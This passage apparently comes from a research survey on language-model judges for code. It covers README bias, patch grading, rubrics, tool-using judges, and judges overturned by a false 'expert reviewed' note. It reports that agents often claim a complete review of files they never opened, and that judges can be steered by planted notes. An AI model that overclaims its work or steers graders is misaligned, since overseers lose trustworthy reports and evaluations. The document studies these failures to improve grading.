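| Refined revision | 86.9% | 16.8% | 89.2% |
| Confident tone | 92.6% | 8.4% | 88.9% |
| Extended, highly detailed | 30.4% | 72.1% | 70.0% |

With the note about a refined revision, the small Qwen judge chose the first answer 87% of the time when it was correct and 83% of the time when it was wrong. Its verdict therefore depended almost entirely on the note rather than the code. Praise for length made the judge more likely to choose the other answer.

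The other small judge, Qwen3-4B, reacted in the same directions but less strongly. It returned a usable verdict on only about 44% of the inputs, so its percentages are less reliable. The GPT judge's accuracy rose by 9 points when the note called the first answer "refined", but following the note always helps when the correct answer comes first, so we can't tell how often the same note would have led this judge to choose a faulty program.

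A judge has some reason to rely on its own instructions, so these results probably overstate how much it would rely on a README. They are more useful as a warning to people who build grading systems, who should leave model names and labels such as "revised version" out of those instructions.

### The coding agent's closing message

A coding agent usually finishes a task by writing a message about what it has done, and a grading system may pass this message to the judge. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested whether such messages make judges accept more failed work. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real GitHub issues in which the repository's own tests are used to check whether a patch has resolved the issue.

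Li used 2,100 patches that 21 configurations of one agent had written for 100 issues. Each judge graded every patch alone, with the agent's own closing message, and with a message that the same agent had written about a different issue. The unrelated message tests whether extra text alone has an effect. The next table shows how the agent's own message affected the judges' acceptance of failed patches. Its first column of figures comes from the study's main experiment, which used patches from 35 configurations on 250 issues and showed the judges only the patches.

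| Judge | Failed patches accepted, patch only (median) | Change with the agent's message (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | −1.5 | −4.2 to +1.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | −0.5 | −2.8 to +1.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | +0.6 | −1.8 to +3.5 |

Li had predicted an increase but did not find one. An average increase of more than about 3.5 points is unlikely for any of the three judges. The unrelated message also made no measurable difference. The agent's own message did not help the judges recognise successful patches either, since their acceptance of those patches changed by less than half a point.

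The agent's version affected the judges' verdicts far more than its message did. In the main experiment, the judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents more often than failed patches from the weaker half on the same issues, by 21 to 26 points depending on the judge. Li found the same pattern in eight configurations of another agent, OpenHands. This is probably because a stronger agent's failed patches look more like working fixes.

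The tests may have mislabelled some of these patches. Li used another model, GPT-5.5, to review a sample of the failed patches that most judges had accepted, with the maintainers' fix for comparison. Its verdicts differed from the test results for 23.4% of the sample. This rate was no higher for patches from stronger agents, so wrong labels probably do not explain the pattern.

There is little evidence that the effect of the message depended on the agent's version. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the average effect ranged from −20 to +11 points across the 21 configurations, but each configuration had few failed patches. The other two judges showed no clear variation.

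Li's result contradicts the earlier ones less directly than it may seem, because Li tested newer judges and used ordinary reports as closing messages, whereas Moon and colleagues used bare assertions of correctness. Li's judges also accepted many failed patches based on the code alone, which left fewer that a message could persuade them to accept. Li cites a study by Advani in which confident closing messages did mislead judges.

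A patch is usually short enough for a judge to compare with its message line by line, but a README may describe a component that should be somewhere among a repository's dozens of files. No one has run Li's experiment on repositories with missing parts.

### How often self-reports are wrong

Trusting an agent's report on its own work can do harm because such reports are often untrue. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) found this in current agents. The study gave 12 models five file-review jobs, such as auditing a billing service for security flaws, and compared each final report with the record of what the agent had opened. It counted a file as touched if the agent had received even one line found only in that file.

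Even by this generous standard, the agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). The agent claimed a complete review in 52.8% of those incomplete runs, did not mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in only 19.6%. Misleading reports, meaning those with false claims or undisclosed gaps, made up between 59.0% (Claude Opus 5) and 96.2% (GPT-5.6-luna) of each model's incomplete runs.

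The false claims also hid worse reviews. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file.

These rates are too high to apply to agents' reports in general. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. The reports also described files that the agents had read, whereas a README describes code that someone has written. Still, the results show that capable agents often describe unfinished work as finished, and an agent that grades repositories could do the same with its own review.

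Documentation in established software projects is much more reliable. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) checked whether the files and folders named in a sample of READMEs and context files from 3,346 open-source projects exist. Coding agents load context files, such as `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md`, at the start of each session.

| Document | Paths named | Not found | Real errors among a sample of those | Estimated share wrong |
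|---|---|---|---|---|
| READMEs | 1,857 | 12.2% | 29% | 3.5% |
| Context files | 41,090 | 5.3% | 42% | 2.2% |

The estimate for READMEs is 0.122 × 0.29, or about 3.5%. Most paths the program could not find were not mistakes. Many were examples, files that a build would generate, or locations in the user's own project.

However, a correct path does not show that the code works. The projects were also active and had several contributors, so their documentation is probably better than that of a repository an agent has just generated.

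Ghimire and Damian found more errors when documents described how the code should be organised. They checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may import which others, and confirmed that the code already broke 33 of them (18%) on the day they were written. One rule prohibited importing the interface library MUI because the team was removing it, but the code still contained 132 such imports. Some of the wrong paths likewise referred to folders that the developers had planned but never created. A generated README can be wrong for the same reason if the agent writes it from its plan and then fails to finish the code.

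### Trust works until the code is missing

Trusting documentation can look like good judgement when most of it is true. Suppose that READMEs contain 1,000 statements about code and 35 of them are false, in line with the estimate for paths. A judge that believes every statement is right 965 times. Another judge reads the code and misjudges 5% of the true statements and 5% of the false ones, so it is right 950 times. The first judge is more accurate overall but catches none of the false statements, while the second catches about 33 of the 35.

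Now suppose that 500 of the 1,000 statements are false because the submissions are unfinished. The trusting judge's accuracy falls to 50%, while the careful judge's stays at 95%. The documentation-only repositories that Hong and colleagues built are the extreme case, because every statement in them about code is false.

A test set made up mostly of complete repositories would therefore hardly reveal the problem. Judges may trust documentation because of how they were trained. Language models learn from a great deal of public code, and if most of its documentation is accurate, a description of a training loop is good evidence that the loop exists. This explanation is plausible but untested. If it is right, the judge's assumption is reasonable on average but fails on the incomplete submissions that a grader most needs to catch.

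### Removing the documentation before grading

The most direct remedy is to delete the documentation before the judge sees the repository. Hong and colleagues' scores give an idea of what this would do, because they graded both documentation-only and empty repositories. A documentation-only repository becomes an empty one if we delete everything in it, including its configuration files.

Deleting the documentation would lower the score only from 4.67 out of 5 to 3.89 with the original prompt, because the judge can still infer the code from the paper. With the file count in the prompt, deletion would lower the score from 3.96 to the minimum of 1.0. With the documentation still present, the instructions added in P2C-Ex lowered the score only to 2.68. Combining deletion with a file count therefore looks more effective than adding instructions, at least when there is no code.

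Most submissions contain some code, and for them deletion has real costs:

- **Settings.** A configuration file may hold the learning rate or the choice of dataset, which the program needs. It is part of the implementation and should stay.
- **Usage.** The README may explain which script to run first or where to download the data. Without it, a judge could report a missing step that the user is supposed to carry out, and a judge that runs the code would have to guess the commands.
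- **Intent.** A comment may explain why the code departs from the paper, for example because the paper leaves out a value. The judge might otherwise treat a deliberate choice as a mistake.
- **Admissions.** A comment such as "TODO: add early stopping" tells the judge exactly what is missing. Deleting all comments removes the honest ones too.

Deleting comments can also break the code. A Python function is valid even if it contains only a docstring, the text that describes the function. If a program removes the docstring without putting `pass` in its place, the file no longer runs, and the judge might report a syntax error that the author never made.

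Deletion also can't remove every suggestive word. The name `load_images` implies that the function loads images, even when its body is empty. Replacing such names with random letters would be a poor solution, because random variable names made the judges in the study by Moon and colleagues accept more faulty programs.

For patches, Li's results suggest that it makes little difference whether the judge sees the agent's closing message, so leaving it out is the simpler choice. For repositories, the evidence is too thin to recommend always deleting the documentation. *Code-QA-Bench* (2026) offers a useful model for a test. It has AI agents answer questions about repositories with and without their docstrings, comments and documentation files, but the agents with documentation also receive an instruction to search it first. A test of judges should use the same instructions in both conditions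 and include repositories whose README describes a component that the researchers have deleted.

Until someone runs such a test, a reasonable compromise is for the judge to decide from the source code and configuration files alone whether each component exists and works. It can then read the README to find out how to use the program and whether the author gives a reason for an unusual choice. The judge could use the README to excuse a departure from the paper, but not to give credit for code it had failed to find.

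It takes less work to grade each repository with and without its documentation and have a person inspect those whose scores differ most. If a score drops sharply without the documentation, the judge may have counted the README as code, or it may have lost information it needed. A small drop doesn't rule out error, because the paper itself can also lead the judge to credit missing code.

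## Splitting the grade into separate checks

Under both the original Paper2Code prompt and P2C-Ex, the judge returns one overall score. Another approach is to split the grade into many small questions and have a program add up the answers. This has worked well in some systems and failed badly in one, and the difference depended largely on where the questions came from.

### PaperBench: thousands of pass-or-fail items

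*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses a grading system of this kind for AI agents that reproduce machine-learning papers. It covers 20 papers from ICML 2024, and the researchers wrote a rubric for each with one of the paper's authors. Each rubric is a tree that divides the whole paper into smaller and smaller requirements, until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees contain 8,316 of these smallest requirements. The judge marks each of them 0 or 1, and a program then works back up the tree, scoring each larger requirement as the weighted average of the requirements directly below it.

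Some items test whether the source code correctly implements something. Others test whether a step ran when the graders executed the submission, or whether the results match the paper. A cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, keeps only the items about source code and does not run the submission.

The judge handles each item in a separate call. If the repository is too long for the prompt, the judge first sees the directory tree and ranks the files by relevance to the item, and a program then supplies at most ten of them. Before giving its verdict, the judge must describe what a correct implementation would look like and compare the submission with that description, naming the files it discusses. It must treat anything that appears to be missing as a failure, and P2C-Ex later used similar instructions on missing code. This rule could occasionally make the judge fail a submission for code that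 it does contain, because the prompt presents the set of files as complete even when the program has left some out. READMEs stay in the prompt for every item, so the judge could still mistake a description for code.

Starace and colleagues tested the judge by grading attempts at five papers by hand and comparing their verdicts with the judge's. The table gives F1 scores and the cost of grading one submission.

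| Judge | All items | Source code | Execution | Results | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 | $120 |
| o3-mini-high | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 | $66 |
| o1-high | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 | $830 |

They chose o3-mini-high, whose overall F1 of 0.83 nearly matched o1-high's at less than a tenth of the cost. They estimated that a human expert would cost about $1,200. But its F1 on source code, the relevant figure for grading without execution, was 0.72. GPT-4o-mini, which Hong and colleagues used as their judge on PaperBench, did only moderately better than random answers.

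An F1 score does not show whether the errors raise or lower the grade. Suppose that a submission satisfies a share m of the rubric by weight, and that the judge passes satisfied items with probability h and unsatisfied ones with probability q. The expected score is

m × h + (1 − m) × q

For an empty repository, m is 0 and the expected score is q, however many items the rubric has. Adding items makes the score vary less but does not remove a judge's general tendency to give unfounded credit.

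Indirect evidence suggests that q was low for o3-mini-high, the same model that gave empty repositories 3.89 out of 5 under the Paper2Code prompt. Excluding disqualified runs, 14 of GPT-4o's 60 attempts at the PaperBench papers scored 0.000. These included two of its three attempts at a paper whose rubric has 872 items about source code. A judge that passed even 1% of such items by mistake would normally have produced a score above zero. But Starace and colleagues do not describe what these submissions contained, and they did not test the judge on a deliberately empty one.

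The main drawback is that each paper's rubric took tens of hours to write. Starace and colleagues found that models such as o1 could not reliably write one from start to finish. They also tried merging the small items into larger ones, which the judge scored between 0 and 1. On one submission this cut the grading cost to a tenth with little loss of accuracy, but in other cases the results were unsatisfactory.

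### Checklists that an agent writes from the repository

By 2026, researchers were using AI agents to write the checklists. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), an agent explored a repository and wrote criteria for fixing an issue, and a judge used them to choose the best of several patches. This beat the strongest alternative the researchers tested by at least 3.5 percentage points. The agent needed to read the repository to write specific, unambiguous criteria.

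Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, adapted this method from choosing patches to grading them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the issue and explores the repository as it stood before the fix, without access to its later history. It then writes about ten yes-or-no criteria, each with a weight from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (essential). It is instructed to write criteria that any correct solution could meet.

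The judge, GPT-5.4, has no tools and cannot see the repository. It receives the issue, the patch and the criteria, but not the weights, and marks each criterion as met or unmet. If criterion i has weight wᵢ, and sᵢ is 1 when the patch meets it and 0 otherwise, the score is

S = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

In one task, Django, a framework for building websites, gave uploaded files inconsistent access permissions. The maintainers fixed this by changing one default setting from `None` to `0o644`. The table shows the shortened criteria and the judge's verdicts on the maintainers' patch.

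| Criterion | Weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the default to 0o644 | 3 | Met |
| Leaves unrelated files alone | 2 | Met |
| Updates the default in the documentation | 2 | Unmet |
| The storage code applies 0o644 on both upload routes by default | 3 | Met |
| Revises the documentation's account of the old inconsistency | 1 | Unmet |
| A permission that the user has set still applies | 3 | Met |
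| Updates the test of the default | 2 | Unmet |
| Both upload routes end with 0o644 | 3 | Met |
| A user can still turn the feature off with `None` | 2 | Met |

The weights add up to 21 and the patch earns 16, so its score is 16/21, or 0.762. The patch is a correct fix, but it loses almost a quarter of the marks because it leaves the documentation and a test unchanged. Two criteria are nearly the same, so the behaviour of the upload routes counts twice.

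Gerek and colleagues tested the method on SWE-bench Verified, using 7,291 patches from fifteen coding systems. On 400 of the 500 tasks, some patches had passed the benchmark's tests and others had failed. The mean AUROC within these tasks was 0.826, so a successful patch outscored a failed one on the same task about 83% of the time. Accuracy varied widely by task. The scores separated the two groups perfectly on 27% of the tasks and did no better than chance on 9%.

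The researchers had tuned the prompt that writes the criteria on 85 of the benchmark's tasks. On the other tasks the AUROC was 0.838, so tuning does not explain the result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 might have memorized some of the published fixes, and successful patches did score higher when they resembled the maintainers' own. But successful patches that differed from the maintainers' in more than variable names still outscored failed ones about 76% of the time.

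A checklist cost a median of $0.25, and grading a patch with it cost about half a cent. The method still uses one fact from the reference implementation, since the target number of criteria depends on how many lines the maintainers' fix changed. Anyone without a fix would need another way to set that target, though in a small test the length of the checklist made almost no difference to the AUROC.

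### Good rankings, uncertain scores

Gerek and colleagues also ranked the fifteen systems using only their failed patches. This ranking almost matched the one by share of tasks solved, with a Spearman correlation of 0.968. They suggest that the score captures partial success, which a pass-or-fail result cannot. Some test records support this, because failed patches from stronger systems more often passed at least some of the tests they were supposed to fix.

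The rubric scores could instead reflect the bias Li found towards failed patches from stronger agents. The correlation was also 0.968 among patches that passed none of the tests they were supposed to fix, and the test records cannot show whether the higher scores for these patches were deserved.

The score becomes less useful as coding systems improve. Successful patches averaged 0.480 points more than failed ones for the weakest system, but only 0.062 points more for the strongest.

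An individual score is also hard to interpret. The maintainers' own patches averaged 0.814, and 9.4% of them scored below 0.5. Of the failed patches, 17.9% scored at least 0.836, the average for successful ones. When the agent wrote a new checklist for the same task, a patch's score changed by 0.11 on average. Scores varied much less across repeated gradings with the same checklist, so it is best to compare scores only between patches graded with the same checklist.

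Some of the errors came from the judge. Twelve of the fourteen systems that attempted the Django permissions task made the same effective change to the setting as the maintainers. The judge marked all four criteria about the resulting behaviour as met for five of these patches and as unmet for the other seven. Four of the patches changed nothing else, yet three scored 0.762 and one scored 0.238. This might have happened because the judge did not have access to the storage code, which shows how Django uses the setting. The four verdicts matched on every patch, so splitting the question into four did not provide four independent checks.

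A checklist can also leave out a basic requirement. One patch for Astropy, an astronomy library, contained a stray line that prevented a module from loading. The patch still scored 0.943 because none of the criteria required valid Python. A syntax checker would have found the fault.

Sometimes the score was arguably better than the tests. In another Django task, a date field crashed when a user entered an enormous year. Nine patches fixed the crash reasonably and scored 1.0, but all nine failed the tests, which required a return value that the issue didn't specify. The maintainers' patch returned that value and scored only 0.773.

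The checklist for the date field also shows how an empty patch could earn credit without any hallucination. Three of its criteria require that valid dates still work, that ordinary invalid dates still produce the fallback text, and that nobody has weakened the tests. An empty patch meets all three, which carry 6 of the 22 points, so it should score at least 0.27. Gerek and colleagues left empty patches out of their analysis. Anyone using such a checklist could grade an empty patch first and treat its score as the zero point.

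### MARCH: separate checks that failed

Checking claims one at a time does not guarantee a better grade. In *MARCH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a system to reduce hallucinations in answers based on retrieved documents. One model plays three roles. The solver answers a question from the documents, and the proposer breaks that answer into small questions, each paired with the answer the solver gave. The checker then answers the small questions from the documents without seeing what the solver wrote, so it cannot simply agree. During training, the model receives a penalty if any of the checker's answers differs from the solver's.

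In *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?*, Aly, Assaf and Kobti (2026) applied the same three roles to judging pairs of correct and faulty programs from CodeJudgeBench. The solver assessed each program, the proposer turned the assessment into claims, and the checker examined each claim using the problem and the program but not the solver's reasoning. The judge chose the program with more claims that passed this check.

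With small Qwen3 models in all the roles, the system picked the correct program in 20.7% of comparisons, compared with 73.4% when the same models were asked directly. The system scored below chance because it often declared a tie, which counted as a failure.

Aly and colleagues explain the failure with two conditions that useful evidence must meet:

- **It must be independent of the answer under review.** In the original MARCH, the checker consulted documents that the solver had not written. For code, its main evidence was the program itself, and it agreed with 80.7% of the claims.
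- **It must differ between the two candidates.** Evidence can be perfectly reliable and still useless if it is the same for both. The system asked identical questions about the two programs in 76.6% of comparisons.

The second condition needs some care, because a rubric also applies the same questions to every patch and still separates good patches from bad ones. The difference is probably in what earns a point. A rubric item describes what a correct patch must do, so a faulty patch should fail it. In MARCH, a program earns a point when the checker agrees with the solver. If both find that a program returns 0 for an empty list, it earns the point even if it should return 1. An accurate description of a faulty program can therefore score as well as an accurate description of a correct one.

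In the invented image classifier from earlier, the data loader is empty and the trainer is missing. A judge misled by the README might claim that the loader normalises the images, and a checker that reads the same README might agree. If the judge never mentions the trainer, the checker has no claim about it to check. A checklist written from the paper would include the trainer regardless of what the judge had noticed. The successful medical pipeline tested by Fox and colleagues also worked this way.

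### Declining to answer

Aly and colleagues used their diagnosis to build a gate that stops the system before it gives a baseless verdict. If the proposer's questions about the two programs are identical, the gate withholds the comparison. It runs before the checker and needs no correct answers or extra model calls.

| Difficulty | Asked directly | MARCH | Comparisons kept by the gate | MARCH on those kept |
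|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 94.3% | 28.7% | 62.5% | 43.5% |
| Medium | 75.0% | 21.2% | 54.3% | 35.4% |
| Hard | 45.1% | 13.5% | 37.9% | 28.9% |
| All | 73.4% | 20.7% | 50.6% | 36.9% |

The gate mostly removed comparisons the system had gotten wrong. The kept half contributed 0.506 × 0.369, or 18.7 percentage points, of the original 20.7% accuracy. The withheld half contributed the other 2.0 points, so the system had been right on only about 4% of those comparisons.

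Even so, the gated system was far less accurate than asking the question directly, which also produced an answer for every comparison. The gate is more useful for warning that a system has no basis for its verdict than for repairing MARCH.

Some of the reported figures are inconsistent. If the questions were identical in 76.6% of all comparisons, the gate should have kept 23.4% of them, not 50.6%. The 76.6% figure may come from only part of the experiment. The inconsistency does not affect the main result, but it leaves unclear how often the questions were identical.

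A repository judge could also answer "cannot tell" on an item when the paper omits a necessary detail or the code depends on a file outside the prompt. PaperBench requires its judge to return 0 or 1 for every item, even when it is unsure. A person, or a judge that can open files and run code, could then examine the items marked "cannot tell". The option should not apply to a missing trainer, because a complete file list and the source code are enough to show that it is absent.

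### HalluJudge: checking the comments themselves

A check can also test the critique itself. *HalluJudge* checks comments that language models write on code changes, and treats a comment as hallucinated if at least one of its claims is not fully supported by the change. In one example, a comment warned of a database attack although the change had nothing to do with database queries.

The researchers tried four prompting strategies:

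- **Direct:** the judge receives the definition and rates the comment from 0 (fully supported) to 4 (completely unsupported).
- **Few-shot:** the prompt adds five examples, one for each rating.
- **Multi-step:** the judge traces each claim to specific lines and looks for support or contradictions before rating the comment.
- **Tree of thoughts:** the judge argues that the comment is supported, argues that it is not, maps its claims to the code, and checks whether it goes beyond the change. It then weighs the evidence.

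They tested the strategies on 143 comments about code at Atlassian, a software company. Human annotators had found 32 of the comments to be hallucinated.

| Strategy | F1, Gemini 3 | F1, GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Few-shot | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Multi-step | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Tree of thoughts | 0.85 | 0.76 |

The paper's abstract pairs the F1 of 0.85 with an average cost of $0.009 per comment, but these figures come from different strategies. The direct prompt cost $0.009 with Gemini 3, while tree of thoughts cost about $0.014. The multi-step prompt, which told the judge to go through the claims within a single answer, did slightly worse than the direct prompt with both models.

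The F1 scores may also look better than they are. Tree of thoughts has a reported recall of 0.85, but no whole number of the 32 hallucinated comments gives that figure, since catching 27 would give 0.84 and catching 28 would give 0.88. The reported figures are therefore probably averages over supported and hallucinated comments. If the averages are weighted by the number of each, a judge that called every comment supported would have a recall of 0.78 and an F1 of 0.68.

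The evidence from developers is weaker still. The researchers collected 557 comments that developers had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down and reported 67% alignment between those ratings and HalluJudge. This figure averages two results for the direct prompt with Gemini 3. Of the comments it judged to be supported, 69% had a thumbs-up, and it judged 65% of the thumbs-up comments to be supported. But 66% of all the comments had a thumbs-up, so filtering out the suspect ones would have raised that share only from 66% to 69%, while removing about a third of the comments developers liked. A thumbs-up is also only a rough guide to accuracy, because a developer can dislike an accurate comment.

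For repository grading, a check like HalluJudge could compare the judge's critique with the repository's files. It might catch a mention of a file that doesn't exist, such as `train.py`, but it would not catch a fault that the critique never mentions. It would therefore supplement a checklist written from the paper, not replace it.

### Listing defects before giving a score

A grader can also keep one overall score but add rules that restrict how the judge reaches it. *The Code of Theseus* (Sas, Mitrović and colleagues, 2026) used such rules to grade documents in which language models described the purpose, requirements and architecture of existing software. The judge, GPT-6 Luna, rated the documents from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, including correctness, completeness and clarity.

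The judge had to identify defects before giving a rating. A major defect normally limited the rating to 3, and several minor ones limited it to 4. A 5 required positive evidence of quality, not just the absence of visible faults. Such caps would tie the score to the reported faults, which the Paper2Code prompts do not do. A program could apply the caps using the severity levels in the critique.

The ratings did not cluster at the top of the scale. The three models that wrote the documents averaged 3.48, 3.02 and 2.84 across 1,000 repositories. The judge was also fairly consistent, with a single-run reliability of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. However, Sas and colleagues did not test the judge without the defect rules, so the rules may not be the reason for the lower scores. They also had no human ratings to check whether the scores were too high or too low.

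Caps work only if the judge detects the defect. The invented critique of the image classifier lists only a minor fault, the lack of a fixed random seed. The missing trainer would not trigger a cap because the judge grades the code as if it existed. Requiring positive evidence could help more if the judge must point to the code that justifies a high score.

Sas and colleagues asked the judge to link each program's requirements to its stated purpose and architecture, then repeated the task as a control with requirements from a different, randomly chosen program. The judge linked 63% to 72% of the statements of purpose when given the right requirements, but only 5% when given the wrong ones. A similar control would suit repository grading well. The judge would grade a submission against an unrelated paper and should give it almost no credit.

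## Judges that open the files and run the code

Most of the judges discussed so far read one long prompt and answered. A judge with tools can list a directory, open a file or run a command, then use the result to decide what to check next. Gerek and colleagues gave such tools to the agent that wrote their checklists but not to the judge that applied them. A judge with tools can discover that a function exists but does nothing, which a file list cannot show. But it can operate the software badly, and sometimes it finds the right evidence and still returns the wrong verdict.

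### What each action can settle

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, describe the difference formally. A judge without tools turns the artefact x and the rest of its prompt C directly into a verdict ŷ:

ŷ = J(x, C)

A judge with tools works in steps:

aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ)

oₜ = Ω(aₜ)

sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

ŷ = g(s_T)

Here sₜ is what the judge has gathered before step t, and π is how it chooses the next action aₜ. The action produces a result oₜ, which u adds to what the judge has gathered. After T steps, g turns all of this into a verdict. With tools, oₜ can come from the repository or a running program instead of from the model. The Paper2Code protocol grades the same prompt eight times and averages the scores, which adds no evidence from either source.

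In the invented image classifier, the README describes a data loader and a trainer, but the loader is empty and the trainer is missing. A judge with tools might run these commands (the notes after # are explanations):

```
$ find . -type f
./README.md
./model.py
./data_loader.py

$ python data_loader.py
                            # no output and no error

$ python -c "from data_loader import load_images; print(load_images('images'))"
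None

$ grep -rniE "epoch|optimi[sz]er|backward" --include="*.py" .
                            # no matches
```

| Statement in the invented critique | Action that settles it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "model.py implements the two-layer classifier from the paper." | Open the file and compare it with the paper | True |
| "data_loader.py reads the images and normalises them." | Open the file, or call the function | False: the function returns nothing |
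| "train.py trains for 50 epochs and stops early when validation loss levels off." | List the files | False: no such file |
| "The only shortcoming is the lack of a fixed random seed." | Check the loader, then search every file for training code | False: two parts are missing |

`python data_loader.py` finishes without an error because the loader's empty function is valid Python, so a judge that treats a clean exit as success would accept the loader. The judge has to call the function and check what it returns. Similarly, running model.py and getting an output of the right shape does not show that the layers match the paper.

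For a repository this small, a fixed prompt would already contain the text of any file the judge could open. Opening files may still help, because the judge would read the two lines of data_loader.py just when it is assessing the loader. Trying to open train.py would also produce an error message, giving the judge explicit text about the missing file, much like the gap markers that helped models in *AbsenceBench*.

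Tools also help with repositories that are too large to fit in a prompt. *Agentic Repository Mining* (2026) had models classify material from repositories by exploring them with ordinary shell commands. The main advantage was that the models did not run out of prompt space, however large the material was. They can still miss relevant information in files they never open.

Some tools give better evidence than others. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two ways of grading 120 computer tasks that agents had carried out, using the same checklist for both. A language-model judge that read the agent's log and could request more screenshots matched the human verdict on 95 tasks, while a program that inspected the application's final state matched it on 113. A screenshot may show only a few lines of a terminal, so the judge has to infer the rest.

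### Code that is present but does not work

In *WebDevJudge*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) wrote 502 checks for web pages to measure what judges miss when they only read code. Each check named something a user should be able to do and the expected result. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 read the code and predicted whether each feature worked. UI-TARS-1.5, an agent that operates software through its visual interface, tried each feature on the running page.

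In the next table, precision is the share of accepted features that worked, and recall is the share of working features that the judge accepted. The last two columns are calculated from the reported figures, which are all consistent with a set of 279 working features and 223 broken ones.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Broken features accepted | Working features rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
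| GPT-4.1, reading code | 72.1% | 90.0% | 75.1% | 97 (43%) | 28 (10%) |
| DeepSeek-V3, reading code | 69.6% | 93.5% | 73.7% | 114 (51%) | 18 (6%) |
| UI-TARS-1.5, using the page | 82.4% | 70.3% | 75.1% | 42 (19%) | 83 (30%) |

The judges that read code and the agent are almost equally accurate, but they make very different errors. The judges that read code accepted about half of the broken features. Li and colleagues explain that these models could find the relevant code but could not check what it did when it ran. The agent accepted far fewer broken features but rejected 30% of the working ones, often because it failed to navigate the page or misread it, then reported its own mistake as a fault in the page.

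If the main concern is unfounded credit, the agent's errors are the less harmful kind. But the comparison changed the model as well as the access, so we can't attribute the whole difference to running the page. The models also date from 2025, and agents have since become much better at operating software, so a current one would probably reject fewer working features. A stronger model that only reads code should improve too, although some failures will still depend on things outside that code, such as how a library behaves.

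In a larger test, the judges had to predict which of two web pages human experts preferred. GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts 65.0% of the time when it graded each page against a checklist. A pipeline built around UI-TARS agreed 60.6% of the time, partly because mistakes in planning the tests added to mistakes in carrying them out. Combining the two judges produced 66.2% agreement, slightly more than GPT-4.1 alone.

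That combination accepted an interactive feature if either judge accepted it. This rule can pass working features that the agent failed to operate, but it also passes every broken feature that either judge accepted. If both judges had to accept, at most 42 of the 223 broken features in the 502 checks could pass, but at least 83 of the 279 working ones would fail.

Results from broader comparisons are also mixed. The survey by You and colleagues compared five judging systems that use tools or several cooperating models against three reasoning models trained to judge without either. On RM-Bench, the best of the five systems scored 83.7% and the best reasoning model 73.9%. On JudgeBench, the best reasoning model scored 67.7% and the best of the five systems 66.7%, with most of the others much lower. Both benchmarks ask which of two fixed answers is better, which a judge can often decide without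 looking anything up. The scores are therefore little guide to how well a judge grades a repository, where it may have to run the code to find the deciding fact.

### Finding the evidence and overruling it

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested whether judges that check the work themselves are hard to mislead. The judges could run code, query databases and inspect files. Each received a full record of an agent's work on a task and was told to investigate before giving a verdict. The tasks came from five datasets and included sorting files, changing databases, fixing software issues and answering questions from the web. Tests or other programs supplied the correct verdicts.

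The judge graded each piece of work three times, and the majority verdict counted. It then graded the work three more times with a false note in its instructions saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict. The table shows what happened to verdicts that had been correct.

| Judge | Correct without the note | Of these, wrong with the note | Accuracy without the note | Accuracy if the note always opposed the truth |
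|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 747 | 287 (38%) | 76.3% | 47.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 731 | 78 (11%) | 74.7% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 707 | 169 (24%) | 72.1% | 54.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 691 | 196 (28%) | 70.5% | 50.5% |

Across the 20 combinations of judge and dataset, the note overturned an average of 31% of correct verdicts, ranging from 3% to 77%. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without the note and the least accurate with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was least affected by the note, but it had produced the work in two of the datasets and may have favoured its own output.

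It is reasonable to give some weight to an expert's opinion, but the judges had the tools to find out that the note was false. Even with a much weaker note, in which the reviewer admitted "I only skimmed this quickly" and merely thought that the agent might not have finished, an average of 11% of the correct verdicts still changed. Some of those changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

One task was to sort nine files into three folders by size. Without the note, the judge measured the files, found all nine in the right folders and passed the work. With the note, it made the same checks and wrote that all nine were correctly classified. It then inferred from the word "backup" in the directory's name that the real test must look at another directory. A command it had run showed that this directory was the workspace under evaluation, but it failed the work anyway, with a stated confidence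 of 0.82.

This is evaluator hallucination, since the judge's own evidence contradicted its reason for failing the work. But the two Claude judges usually deferred to the note without inventing anything. Three models, including Claude Opus 4.7 itself, compared each overturned verdict with the judge's original run. They concluded that the judge had found the correct answer before deferring in 67% of Sonnet's cases and 75% of Opus's. The two open models more often made up a reason or stopped looking too soon.

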